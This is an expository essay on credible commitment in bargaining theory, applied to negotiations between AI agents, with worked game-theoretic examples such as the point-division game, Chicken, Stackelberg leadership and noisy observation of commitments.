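# Credible commitment in bargaining and the advantage it could give more capable AI agents

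## Bargaining and the power to bind oneself

Parties bargain when several agreements would leave all of them better off than no agreement, but they want different ones. A buyer and a seller might bargain over the price of a house, or a union and an employer over wages. They look for deals that increase the total gain, but they also have to divide it, and more for one party means less for the other. A *commitment* can change how they divide it. A party makes a commitment by preventing itself from departing from a stated course of action, or by ensuring that it would be penalized for doing so. The commitment is *credible* when the other side believes it, because the party will in fact carry the action out.

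Economists have studied commitment in bargaining since the 1950s, mostly among people, firms and states. It can now be studied among AI agents too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. They expected agents to deal with one another far more often in the future, though such deployments were still fairly rare when they wrote.

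### Two agents and 100 points

Take two AI agents, A and B, that have to divide 100 points. If they agree on a split, each gets its part. If they never agree, both get 0. (The example and every number worked out on it are illustrations; none comes from an experiment.)

The *disagreement outcome* is what each side gets without a deal, here 0 points. An agent's *reservation value* is the least it would accept rather than take the disagreement outcome. Here that is also 0, or 1 point if the agent insists on being strictly better off. Every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is therefore better for both agents than no deal. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that at any point in such a range at least one party would have been willing to retreat further, and the other party knows it. The agents therefore can't settle on a split by logic alone.

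The standard tool for predicting play is the *Nash equilibrium*. The game theorist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines it as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy maximises that player's expected payoff if the others play as predicted. Suppose A and B write down their demands at the same time. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium because an agent that asked for 51 instead would get 0, and one that asked for 49 would get 49. Demands of 80 and 20 are also an equilibrium for the same reason, as are demands of 3 and 97.

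Nothing distinguishes A from B, so 50/50 is the division each can most easily expect the other to expect. Myerson credits Schelling with this idea, called the *focal point*. Anything in a game's surroundings or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so rationally to play it. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome, also gives an even split, since x(100 − x) is largest at x = 50. The baseline is therefore 50 points each when neither agent can bind itself. This is an assumption, but a mild one for two agents in identical positions.

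### Why a bare announcement fails

Now A declares, "I will refuse anything under 80." B can concede and take 20, or hold out for the even split. If B holds out, A has to choose between 50 points and none.

One Nash equilibrium of this small game gives A what it wants. If B expects A to refuse 50, B does best to concede, because 20 points is better than 0. If B concedes, A never has to carry out its plan, so A loses nothing by having it. Neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. But this equilibrium depends on a refusal A would not go through with. Once B has held out, A can accept 50 points or refuse and get nothing, so A accepts. B can foresee this, so B holds out, and the agents split 50/50, as they would have if A had said nothing.

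*Subgame perfection* rules out the first equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every self-contained later part of it (a subgame), including parts the players do not expect to reach. "Refuse 50" fails this requirement in the subgame that begins once B has held out. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965, and Myerson traces the surrounding work partly to Schelling. In 1964, Selten had remarked that the cooperative game theory of the day assumed away the problem of how people commit themselves to threats and promises.

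Suppose instead that A makes its refusal binding before B answers. A might hand the decision to a program that rejects every offer below 80 and that A cannot alter. This is one of several *commitment devices* available to software. A's announcement to B can be worded exactly as before.

| | B concedes | B holds out for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A has only announced** | A 80, B 20 | A gives in: A 50, B 50 |
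| **A has locked the refusal in** | A 80, B 20 | No deal: A 0, B 0 |

Only the right-hand column changes. B gets 20 points if it concedes. When A merely announces that it will refuse, B expects 50 from holding out, so it holds out. Once A's refusal is locked in, holding out would get B 0, so it concedes. A, the *leader*, gets 80 points instead of 50 by giving up an option it would later have wanted. B, the *follower*, sees the commitment and makes its best response.

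The prediction that B takes 20 assumes that B cares only about points. In laboratory games of this kind, people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the sum, and whether a given AI agent does the same needs to be tested. The ability to make a truly final offer is also itself a commitment. If B could make A one offer and then leave for good, B could offer 1 point and A would do better to accept it.

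### Fewer options, stronger position

The central claim of Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a later reminiscence, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than from the book itself. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it down.

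Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't work if the seller knows the true figure, so the buyer makes the claim true. He places an enforceable, irrevocable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and Schelling allows that the seller might keep it out of spite.

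A commitment holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain from breaking it. With a forfeit of $2,000, the buyer would still have paid up to $18,000, and the seller would have known it. Likewise, if A stakes 60 points on refusing anything under 80, it will turn down 50 but accept 70.

The bet also has to be visible to the seller and hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller would then be bargaining with the third party instead of the buyer, so the bet works only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to give way.

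Much of the rest of the essay is about less artificial ways to give up one's freedom. Union negotiators who want $2 an hour and expect a counter-offer of $1.60 stir up their members until they would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2. An executive branch negotiates abroad under a law that the legislature will not reconvene in time to change. In each case, having less discretion makes the negotiator's position firmer. The negotiators leave the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a breakdown.

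The game of Chicken is a simple example of this. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In a common set of payoffs, both get 0 if both swerve, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 while the other gets +1, and both get −1,000 if they crash. There are two equilibria in which each driver picks a definite move. In both, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. If one driver tears off the steering wheel in plain view, the other must choose between −1 and −1,000, and so does better by swerving.

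Once both agents in the running example are able to lock in a demand for 80, the decision whether to do so is a game of Chicken as well:

| | B does not lock | B locks in a demand for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not lock** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 80 |
| **A locks in a demand for 80** | A 80, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

The outcomes rank in the same order as in the game of chicken. An agent does best by holding firm alone, second best when both are moderate, third best by giving way, and worst when both hold firm. But an agent that locks against a locked opponent loses only 20 points compared with giving way, while the driver loses 999, so each agent has less reason to avoid locking.

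### Threats, promises and talk

A warning tells the other side what one would do anyway. If A has another partner offering 60 points and says it will leave if offered less, it is reporting its incentives, and it needs only some proof that the other partner exists to be believed. A threat, in one of the senses Schelling gives the word, is a statement that one will do something one would not want to do, either before the event or after it.

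Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and A threatens to delete some of B's data unless B concedes 80. Deletion would lose B 40 points and A 5. If B insists on 50/50 anyway, deleting the data would take A from 50 points to 45, so an unbound A leaves it alone and B can ignore the threat. If A has bound itself to delete, B gets 20 points by conceding and 10 by holding out, so B concedes and A deletes nothing. A threat is less likely to need carrying out when the threatener is more certain to follow through.

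A commitment can also make a promise credible, which can leave both sides better off. Suppose the 100 points come into existence only after B does some work that costs it 10, and that they go to A, which is due to pass 50 on to B. Once B has done the work, A does best to keep everything. B foresees ending up at −10 and never starts, so both get 0. If A can place 50 points in escrow, payable when the work is complete, A ends with 50 and B with 40. Schelling gives the example of a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would have trouble borrowing money.

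Promises also differ from threats and locked demands in who can cancel them. The party who receives a promise may release the promiser from it, but the target of a threat or locked demand must not be able to cancel it, because the target would do so.

Non-binding talk does not change the parties' options or payoffs. It can still help when they mainly need to coordinate. For example, an agent that opens with "fifty each?" may settle which of many equilibria they play. But such talk cannot give A a reason to refuse 50 points when the alternative is nothing.

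### The same power in cooperation and extortion

Hammond and colleagues define commitment for AI agents much as above, as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that it either cannot renege or would be significantly worse off if it did. They call a commitment credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. This is slightly looser than the sense in the opening paragraph, because a bluff that everyone believes would qualify. The difference matters to anyone auditing a system, because a bluff stops working once someone tests it.

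They describe the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use", and the escrow and deletion examples show why. In both, A needs a way to make B certain that A will do something it will later prefer to avoid. B gains 40 points from A's having that ability in the escrow example but loses 30 in the deletion example. A designer who gives agents a general-purpose way to bind themselves makes both outcomes possible.

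Allowing commitments to promises but not to threats would still permit some harmful commitments and would rule out some useful ones. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files on payment. They also accept that threats can deter socially harmful behaviour. Their example of a cooperative use is an AI system that credibly commits to erasing private information after using it, which a human confidant cannot do at will.

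Hammond and colleagues also cite the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Automation made the threat of retaliation credible but left little chance of calling off a launch that began by mistake. They see the same incentive with AI, since some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which is a reason to hand them to machines. These cases show how the mechanism works but don't show how often it will appear among deployed agents. The limits Hammond and colleagues propose on commitment power are a matter of how the setting is designed.

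### What "more capable" means

One agent is more capable than another, in the sense relevant to commitment, if it predicts the other's responses better, plans further ahead, acts faster, or is better at binding itself and checking whether others are bound. Such a difference is a *capability gap*.

A better outside option helps A by improving its disagreement outcome, which is what it gets if talks fail. If A could get 30 points elsewhere instead of 0, an agreement would create 70 points of gain, and splitting that gain evenly would give A 65 and B 35. Binding itself to refuse less than 80 gets A 80 without changing its disagreement outcome. Wealth alone doesn't make such a refusal credible, because an agent with a million points in reserve still prefers 50 to 0, and B knows it. Wealth might let A put up a larger stake that it forfeits if it backs down, but then the credibility would come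 from the stake.

Schelling comes closest to describing a capability gap when he imagines a society in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, but only for members of a certain cult. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage. When a buyer in the cult swears to pay no more than $16,000, that offer is final, but a seller outside it who asks for $19,000 can still accept less.

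He also denies that intelligence, skill in debate or financial strength are general advantages in bargaining, and argues that they are often disadvantages. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it. Similarly, in the running example, if A locks in its demand for 80 but B cannot tell a lock from a bare announcement, B holds out for 50, and A, which can no longer accept that, gets nothing.

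## Working out what a commitment is worth to one side

A's locked demand for 80 got it 80 points from an opponent that could see the lock, and nothing from one that could not. Anyone estimating what a commitment is worth therefore has to predict the other side's reply. Suppose for now that only the leader can commit, and that the follower sees exactly what the leader has committed to. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in the 1930s to study competing firms. The value of committing comes out of five steps:

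1. Write down what each side gets from every combination of actions.
2. Find the outcome if neither side commits.
3. Find the follower's best reply to each commitment the leader could make.
4. Choose the commitment that leaves the leader best off, given that reply.
5. Subtract the leader's payoff in step 2 from its payoff in step 4.

In the running example, the agents split the points 50/50 if neither commits. B would rather have 1 point than none, so it accepts any demand up to 99, and A's best commitment is to demand 99. Being able to commit is therefore worth 49 points to A, the difference between 99 and 50. The demand for 80 gained A only 30 points because it was lower than B would have accepted.

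A's gain of 49 points depends heavily on the assumed even split. If custom already gave A 80 points, the same commitment would add 19. Demands of 99 and 1 were already an equilibrium when both agents wrote down their demands at the same time, so A's commitment only settles which of many equilibria they reach.

### Committing to an action or to a lottery

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game in which the leader can get more than it would in any equilibrium. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

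| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can see this, so without commitment it plays Left and each side gets 1. If the leader binds itself to Down before the follower moves, the follower does better by playing Right, and the leader gets 2. Merely announcing Down would fail here too, because Up would still give the leader 1 more.

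Committing to Down is a *pure* commitment, because it fixes a single action. The leader can do better with a *mixed* commitment, which fixes the probabilities of its actions. Suppose it commits to playing Down with probability p and Up otherwise. The follower expects p from Right and 1 − p from Left, so it plays Right whenever p is above one half. The leader then expects 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so it wants p as low as possible while the follower still plays Right. At p = 0.51 it expects 2.49. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it still plays Right the leader expects 2.5. The ability to commit is therefore worth 1 to the leader if it can make only pure commitments, and 1.5 if it can make mixed ones. The follower gets 1 under the pure commitment, the same as without commitment, but expects only 0.5 under the mixed one.

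For this to work, the follower must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and then showed the follower a binding choice of Up or Down, the follower would answer Up with Left, and the leader would average only 1.5. A software agent might publish a program that draws its random number after the follower has moved. People more often rely on reputation. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes ARMOR, a system that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. Someone who watches the airport for months can learn how often the police check each road, but not which road they will check today.

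### Two firms choosing output

The same steps work when the leader chooses a quantity, although the total to be divided then changes too. In another made-up example, two firms make an identical product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that expects its rival to produce y expects to earn x(12 − x − y) from producing x, so its best output is (12 − y)/2. When the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

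Now suppose one firm commits to an output x first. The follower produces (12 − x)/2 and the price is also (12 − x)/2, so the leader earns x(12 − x)/2, which is largest at x = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Being able to commit is worth 2 to the leader and costs the follower 7, so together the firms earn 27 instead of 32.

The leader needs something that binds it to its chosen output, because once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn 20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5. A follower that expected the cut would produce more than 3.

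### What a leader can count on

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader's gain in such games is no accident. In a two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader that can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as it would in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Conitzer gives the intuition. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in its favourite Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower would have used there is still a best reply, so the leader loses nothing if the follower breaks ties in its favour. Von Stengel and Zamir proved the same for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

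An indifferent follower might choose the reply that is worse for the leader, so the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs can form an interval instead of a single number. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) explains that the interval shrinks to a point if the game is *non-degenerate*. For the leader, this means that a mixture of k actions never leaves the follower with more than k equally good replies. The leader can then adjust its probabilities slightly to make the reply it wants strictly best. In Conitzer's game, changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.51 does this and lowers the leader's payoff by 0.01.

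Leonardos and Melolidakis also prove that if the leader's best commitment in a non-degenerate game is pure, that commitment and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. So when a leader can improve on every Nash equilibrium, its best commitment is a mixed one, as in Conitzer's game. (The proof covers games with finitely many actions, and the two firms choose from a continuous range.)

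### Where committing hurts, and where following pays more

A leader that can make only pure commitments, meaning commitments to a single action, can do worse by committing than by not committing. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Without commitment, both play heads half the time and average 0. If the leader commits to heads, the follower plays tails and the leader loses 1. Committing to a fair coin toss gets the leader 0 on average, the same as not committing.

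Matching pennies is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer points out that the best mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts in any two-player zero-sum game if the opponent plays well, which follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Dividing 100 points isn't zero-sum, since both agents lose if they fail to agree, and A's locked demand works only because B would share that loss.

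A leader can also gain from committing and still earn less than the follower. Suppose two firms sell similar products and compete on price, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one commits first, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.14, while the follower charges 4.07 and earns 33.15. The leader gains 0.14 by committing, but would have gained 1.15 if its rival had led. The leader's higher price lets the follower charge more too, whereas when the firms chose output, the leader's commitment made the follower produce less.

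The shared gain can be much larger, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the usual version, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers differ, both players receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other by 1, and in the only Nash equilibrium both name 2. If a leader commits to 100, the follower names 99 and gets 101, and the leader gets 97. Leonardos and Melolidakis found that the best mixed commitment gives leader and follower identical payoffs, close to the best outcome the two could reach together. It is also close to how people play in experiments. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives another example where the follower gains from the leader's best commitment, in a contest over several battlefields.

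### Finding the best commitment by computer

Step 3 looks hopeless for mixed commitments because there are infinitely many of them. Trying a grid of probabilities doesn't help much, since with ten actions and steps of 1 per cent, the grid has about 4.3 trillion points.

The method that works starts from the follower's actions instead. Pick one of them, b, and ask how much the leader could earn from a commitment to which b is a best reply. If p(a) is the probability the leader gives to its action a, and u and v are the leader's and follower's payoffs, the problem is to

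- maximise the sum over a of p(a)·u(a, b),
- subject to the sum over a of p(a)·[v(a, b) − v(a, b′)] being at least 0 for every other follower action b′,
- with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1.

Everything here is linear in the probabilities, so the problem for each follower action is a *linear program*, which computers solve efficiently even when it is large. Solving one for each action and keeping the best answer gives the leader's best commitment. In Conitzer's game, Left is a best reply when p, the probability of Down, is at most one half, and the leader then expects 1 − p, which is at most 1. Right is a best reply when p is at least one half, and the leader can then expect at most 2.5. Nobody has found a comparably fast method for computing Nash equilibria in general.

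This method assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. Letchford proved that the problem becomes *NP-hard* when the follower may be one of several types with different payoffs, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. In many of these cases, even a good approximation is hard to find. Games with several moves also usually become NP-hard once they include chance events or hidden information, although Letchford found fast algorithms for four simpler kinds.

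These results describe the worst case as games grow, so more computing power might help an agent in complicated settings, but simple bargaining problems can stay easy. Suppose B has another offer worth 30 points with probability one half, and A can't tell whether it does. Demanding 99 points succeeds half the time and averages 49.5, while demanding 69 always succeeds, so A should demand 69. If the probability of the other offer is only one quarter, demanding 99 averages 74.25, so A should demand 99 even though the talks will fail a quarter of the time.

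### How large the gain can be

Letchford measures the value of commitment by dividing the leader's payoff with commitment by its payoff without. In Conitzer's game, this ratio is 2 for pure commitments and 2.5 for mixed ones. Letchford shows that the ratio has no upper limit, even when each player has only two actions. In one of his games, the leader gets a small amount ε without commitment and 1 − ε with a pure commitment, so the ratio is 99 when ε is 0.01 and grows as ε shrinks. The leader's payoff from a mixed commitment can also exceed its payoff from a pure one by any factor.

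These ratios are very large because the payoff without commitment is close to zero. When ε is 0.01, the leader gains 0.98 by committing. Adding the same constant to every payoff also changes the ratio, even though it doesn't affect how anyone plays. An auditor is usually better off reporting the difference between the two payoffs.

The structure of a game can limit how much a player gains from commitment. Letchford considers games in which each of n players sends one unit of traffic across a network, and the cost of using a road is proportional to the number of players on it. Commitment can cut the cost to the leader (the player who commits) by a factor of at most n. At best, the leader gets its preferred route to itself. Without commitment, it can still take that route, and even if all n − 1 other players use it too, its cost is only n times as high.

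### Promised payments and partial commitments

So far the leader has committed only to its own actions, but it might also promise to pay the follower if a particular outcome occurs. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) gives a game in which the leader needs both kinds of commitment.

The leader's payoff again comes first, but here each row is one of the follower's actions.

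| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader wants the follower to play Left, so it commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three actions then has an expected payoff of 2/3, and if the follower chooses Left, the leader's expected payoff is 1/3. Without the payment, the follower would never strictly prefer Left to Right. If the leader were certain to play Bottom, it would have to pay the follower 2 to give up Middle, and 2 is all the leader gains from Left.

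With two players, solving one linear program per follower action still finds the best commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the problem is NP-hard with three players, even if the leader has only one action and decides only what to pay. It is also NP-hard with two players if the follower has private information about its own payoffs.

Sometimes the follower can observe only part of what the leader does. An agent that published some of its code and kept the rest private would be in this position. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, works through a game in which the leader has four actions, a to d:

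| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower plays Right, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can play a and b with equal probability, which makes Left a best reply and gives the leader 6.5. If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, a commitment to b is no longer credible, because a always gives the leader more and the follower wouldn't notice the switch. The leader's best commitment is then to play a and d with equal probability. The follower replies by playing Left and Right with equal probability, and the leader gets 3.5. This partial commitment adds 1.5 points to what the leader gets without commitment, while full commitment adds 4.5. Finding the best partial commitment is NP-hard, even when the follower confuses actions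 only in pairs.

A leader may also be able to rule out some actions without committing to a single one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows that if the available commitments divide the leader's range of actions into intervals, its payoff lies between what it would get from moving simultaneously and from full commitment. How much the leader gains depends on which actions it can rule out. In the two-firm example, a leader that can promise only to produce at least 6 still earns 18, because it would like to produce less and the promise prevents that. A promise to produce at most 6 gains it nothing, since both firms then produce 4.

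With other menus of commitments, the leader can do worse than if the firms had moved at the same time. In one example from Bizzotto and colleagues, the leader has to choose between a band of low outputs and everything outside that band. If the follower expects the leader to produce an output below the band after choosing the outside set, the leader settles for the band and earns less than it would in simultaneous play. They note that a leader free to make no commitment avoids this. A menu of commitments for AI agents should therefore include the option to make none.

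### When the follower can't see clearly

All these calculations assume that the follower sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

Conitzer's two-by-two game, again with illustrative numbers, shows why. Suppose the leader binds itself to Up or Down, and the follower gets a report of the choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is sure the leader will choose Down, it treats any report of Up as an error and plays Right regardless. But then the leader does better by choosing Up and getting 3. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore Up and Left, and the leader gets 1, the same as if it couldn't commit.

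van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the leader chooses Down 99 per cent of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing to answer it with Right about 49 per cent of the time. This makes Up and Down equally good for the leader, which expects about 1.99. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, credits Bagwell himself with noticing such an equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with more players, too, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise, except when payoffs happen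 to line up in special ways.

So theory allows the leader either 1 or almost 2, and the evidence is mixed on which to expect. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied a wide range of learning and evolutionary models to Bagwell's game and found that almost all of them allowed the outcome with no first-mover advantage. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game, which differed in signal quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. None of this work tested present-day AI agents. Until someone does, an auditor who finds noise in the follower's view of the leader's move should report both figures.

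Even a small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. If the follower is sure what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay to check, so the leader can do something else. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games such a cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't see the leader's actions. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

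Mixed commitments have a further weakness when the follower has to infer the probabilities from past behaviour. The leader's best mixture leaves the follower almost indifferent, so a small sampling error can lead it to choose the wrong reply. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game plays Down 51 per cent of the time, and the follower watches 25 rounds and replies to whichever action it saw more often. The follower will wrongly play Left about 46 per cent of the time, giving the leader an expected payoff of about 1.57, less than the 2 it would get from always playing Down. If the leader played Down 70 per cent of the time, it would expect about 2.27. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives an example in which limited observation removes the whole gain from commitment. In another of its examples, the leader does better than it would if the follower knew the probabilities, because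 some of the follower's mistakes help the leader.

### Signs that an estimate is wrong

If the best mixed commitment in a finite two-player game seems to earn the leader less than a Nash equilibrium would, the analyst has probably overlooked a commitment, mispredicted a reply or resolved a tie against the leader. A calculated gain from commitment in a two-player zero-sum game is just as suspicious, unless the opponent is known to play badly.

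If an estimate changes sharply when the follower's payoffs move by a point or two, it probably depends on a tie between the follower's replies. The leader can give up a little to make the reply it wants clearly better for the follower, and the auditor can then recalculate. The outcome without commitment is also worth checking against how the agents behave when neither can bind itself. In the running example, all 49 points depend on an even split that nobody has observed.

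The follower's replies need the same check. If B turns down anything under 30 points, as people often do, A gets nothing by demanding 99. A's best demand is then 70, so being able to commit is worth 20 points instead of 49. The estimate also fails if B can commit too. If B has already locked in a demand for 50, A's demand for 99 leaves them both with nothing.

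## Working out what happens when both sides try to commit

Suppose both agents can try to lock in a demand for 80. Each decides whether to try before seeing what the other has done. The locks sometimes fail, because a contract might contain a loophole or an operator might be able to override the program. The *commitment success rate*, q, is the probability that an attempted commitment holds and that the other side believes it. For simplicity, q is the same for both agents, and the two locks hold or fail independently.

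Both agents then see which locks held. The payoffs are the same as before: 80 against 20 if one lock held, 0 each if both did, and 50 each if neither did. (All the numbers worked out on A and B below are again illustrations.)

### Two locks that may fail

If B doesn't try, A gets 50 by not trying either, and 80q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 30q by trying. So A should try. If B does try, A expects

- 20q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 30q if it doesn't try,
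- 80q(1 − q) + 20q(1 − q) + 50(1 − q)² = 50 − 50q² if it does.

Trying is better when 30q is more than 50q², that is, when q is below 0.6. Trying is then a *dominant strategy*, meaning each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does. At q = 0.5, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| q = 0.5 | B doesn't try | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 50, 50 | 35, 65 |
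| **A tries** | 65, 35 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Both agents try to commit, and each expects to get 37.5 points. Both commitments hold 25 per cent of the time, and then neither agent gets anything. The agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both would be better off if neither tried, but either could then gain 15 points by trying alone.

At q = 0.9 the game changes.

| q = 0.9 | B doesn't try | B tries |
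|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't try** | 50, 50 | 23, 77 |
| **A tries** | 77, 23 | 9.5, 9.5 |

A should still try if B doesn't, but it now does better to hold back if B tries. This is Chicken again, with two equilibria in which only one side gives way, and nothing in the agents' positions determines which side that is. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each agent tries with probability p. An agent that holds back expects 50 − 27p and one that tries expects 77 − 67.5p, which are equal when p is two thirds. Each agent then expects 32. Each ends up locked with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so conflict occurs 36 per cent of the time.

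| q | What each agent does | Each expects | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | tries | 49.5 | 1% |
| 0.3 | tries | 45.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | tries | 37.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | tries | 32 | 36% |
| 0.9 | tries two thirds of the time | 32 | 36% |

Better locks therefore make both agents worse off until q reaches 0.6. Above 0.6, agents in the symmetric equilibrium use their locks less often as the locks become more reliable, and the results stay the same. If the two agents' locks aren't equally reliable, each agent's decision depends on how reliable the other's locks are, so trying to commit is dominant for A when B's locks hold less than 60 per cent of the time.

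The figures also depend on the locks failing independently. If both agents run on one platform, a single outage could release them both. Suppose that q is 0.5 and the locks always hold or fail together. Two agents that both try now expect 25 each, while an agent that holds back against one that tries still expects 35. The game is then Chicken, as it would be at any other q. Before using the table, it is worth checking whether the two agents' locks share a point of failure.

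### When disagreement can't be avoided

When commitments are costly and uncertain to succeed, some inefficiency may be unavoidable, even between two rational parties who know everything relevant about each other. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) surveys the work that led to this key finding and challenged economists' earlier belief that such parties would always reach an efficient deal.

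The formal theory started with Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what it would cost to back down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Both may demand a lot, each hoping that its own cost will be high and the other's low. Crawford showed that disagreement can happen in equilibrium, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if a high cost is improbable. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) analyzed a version where the cost is either zero or larger than the sum at stake. Disagreement is then possible for every probability q of the high cost, and some risk of it is unavoidable when q is below one half.

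The running example shows roughly where the one half comes from. Suppose the agents can choose how much to lock in, and both plan to lock in 50. A considers 99 instead. The switch matters only if A's lock holds. In that case, A gets 0 if B's lock also holds, which has probability q, and 99 if it fails. Demanding 99 is therefore worth 99(1 − q) on average, compared with a certain 50, so A gains from switching when q is below about 0.49. An even split can survive only when commitments are reliable enough that an agent who demanded more would probably get nothing.

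Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. Their model, as Dutta describes it, gives each side a commitment device that works with a fixed probability q. For every q below 1, both sides demand everything, and they clash whenever both devices work, which happens with probability q². At q = 0.9 they would fail to agree 81 per cent of the time, whereas the agents in the running example start to hold back once q passes 0.6.

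The difference comes from what a party gets by yielding. Suppose A and B can each lock in any demand they like, but trying very slightly lowers their payoff.

1. Locking in 50 or less is pointless. An agent that stays free gets at least as much in every case, and it saves the cost of trying.
2. Any demands that remain are above 50, so any two of them clash. If the other agent's lock holds, an agent with a lock of its own gets 0 whatever it demanded. If the other lock fails, it gets whatever it asked for. It may as well ask for all 100.
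3. An agent that yields to a demand for 100 gets nothing. It therefore loses nothing by trying, apart from the tiny cost, and it gains whenever its own lock holds and the other fails.

In the original example, the demand is fixed at 80, so an agent that yields still gets 20. At high q, that 20 is worth more than a small chance of 80. More generally, if both agents can lock in only a demand of d, trying is dominant when q is below (d − 50)/50. The threshold is 0.2 for a demand of 60, 0.6 for 80 and 1 for 100. With larger demands, both sides keep trying over a wider range of q, because whoever gives way gets less.

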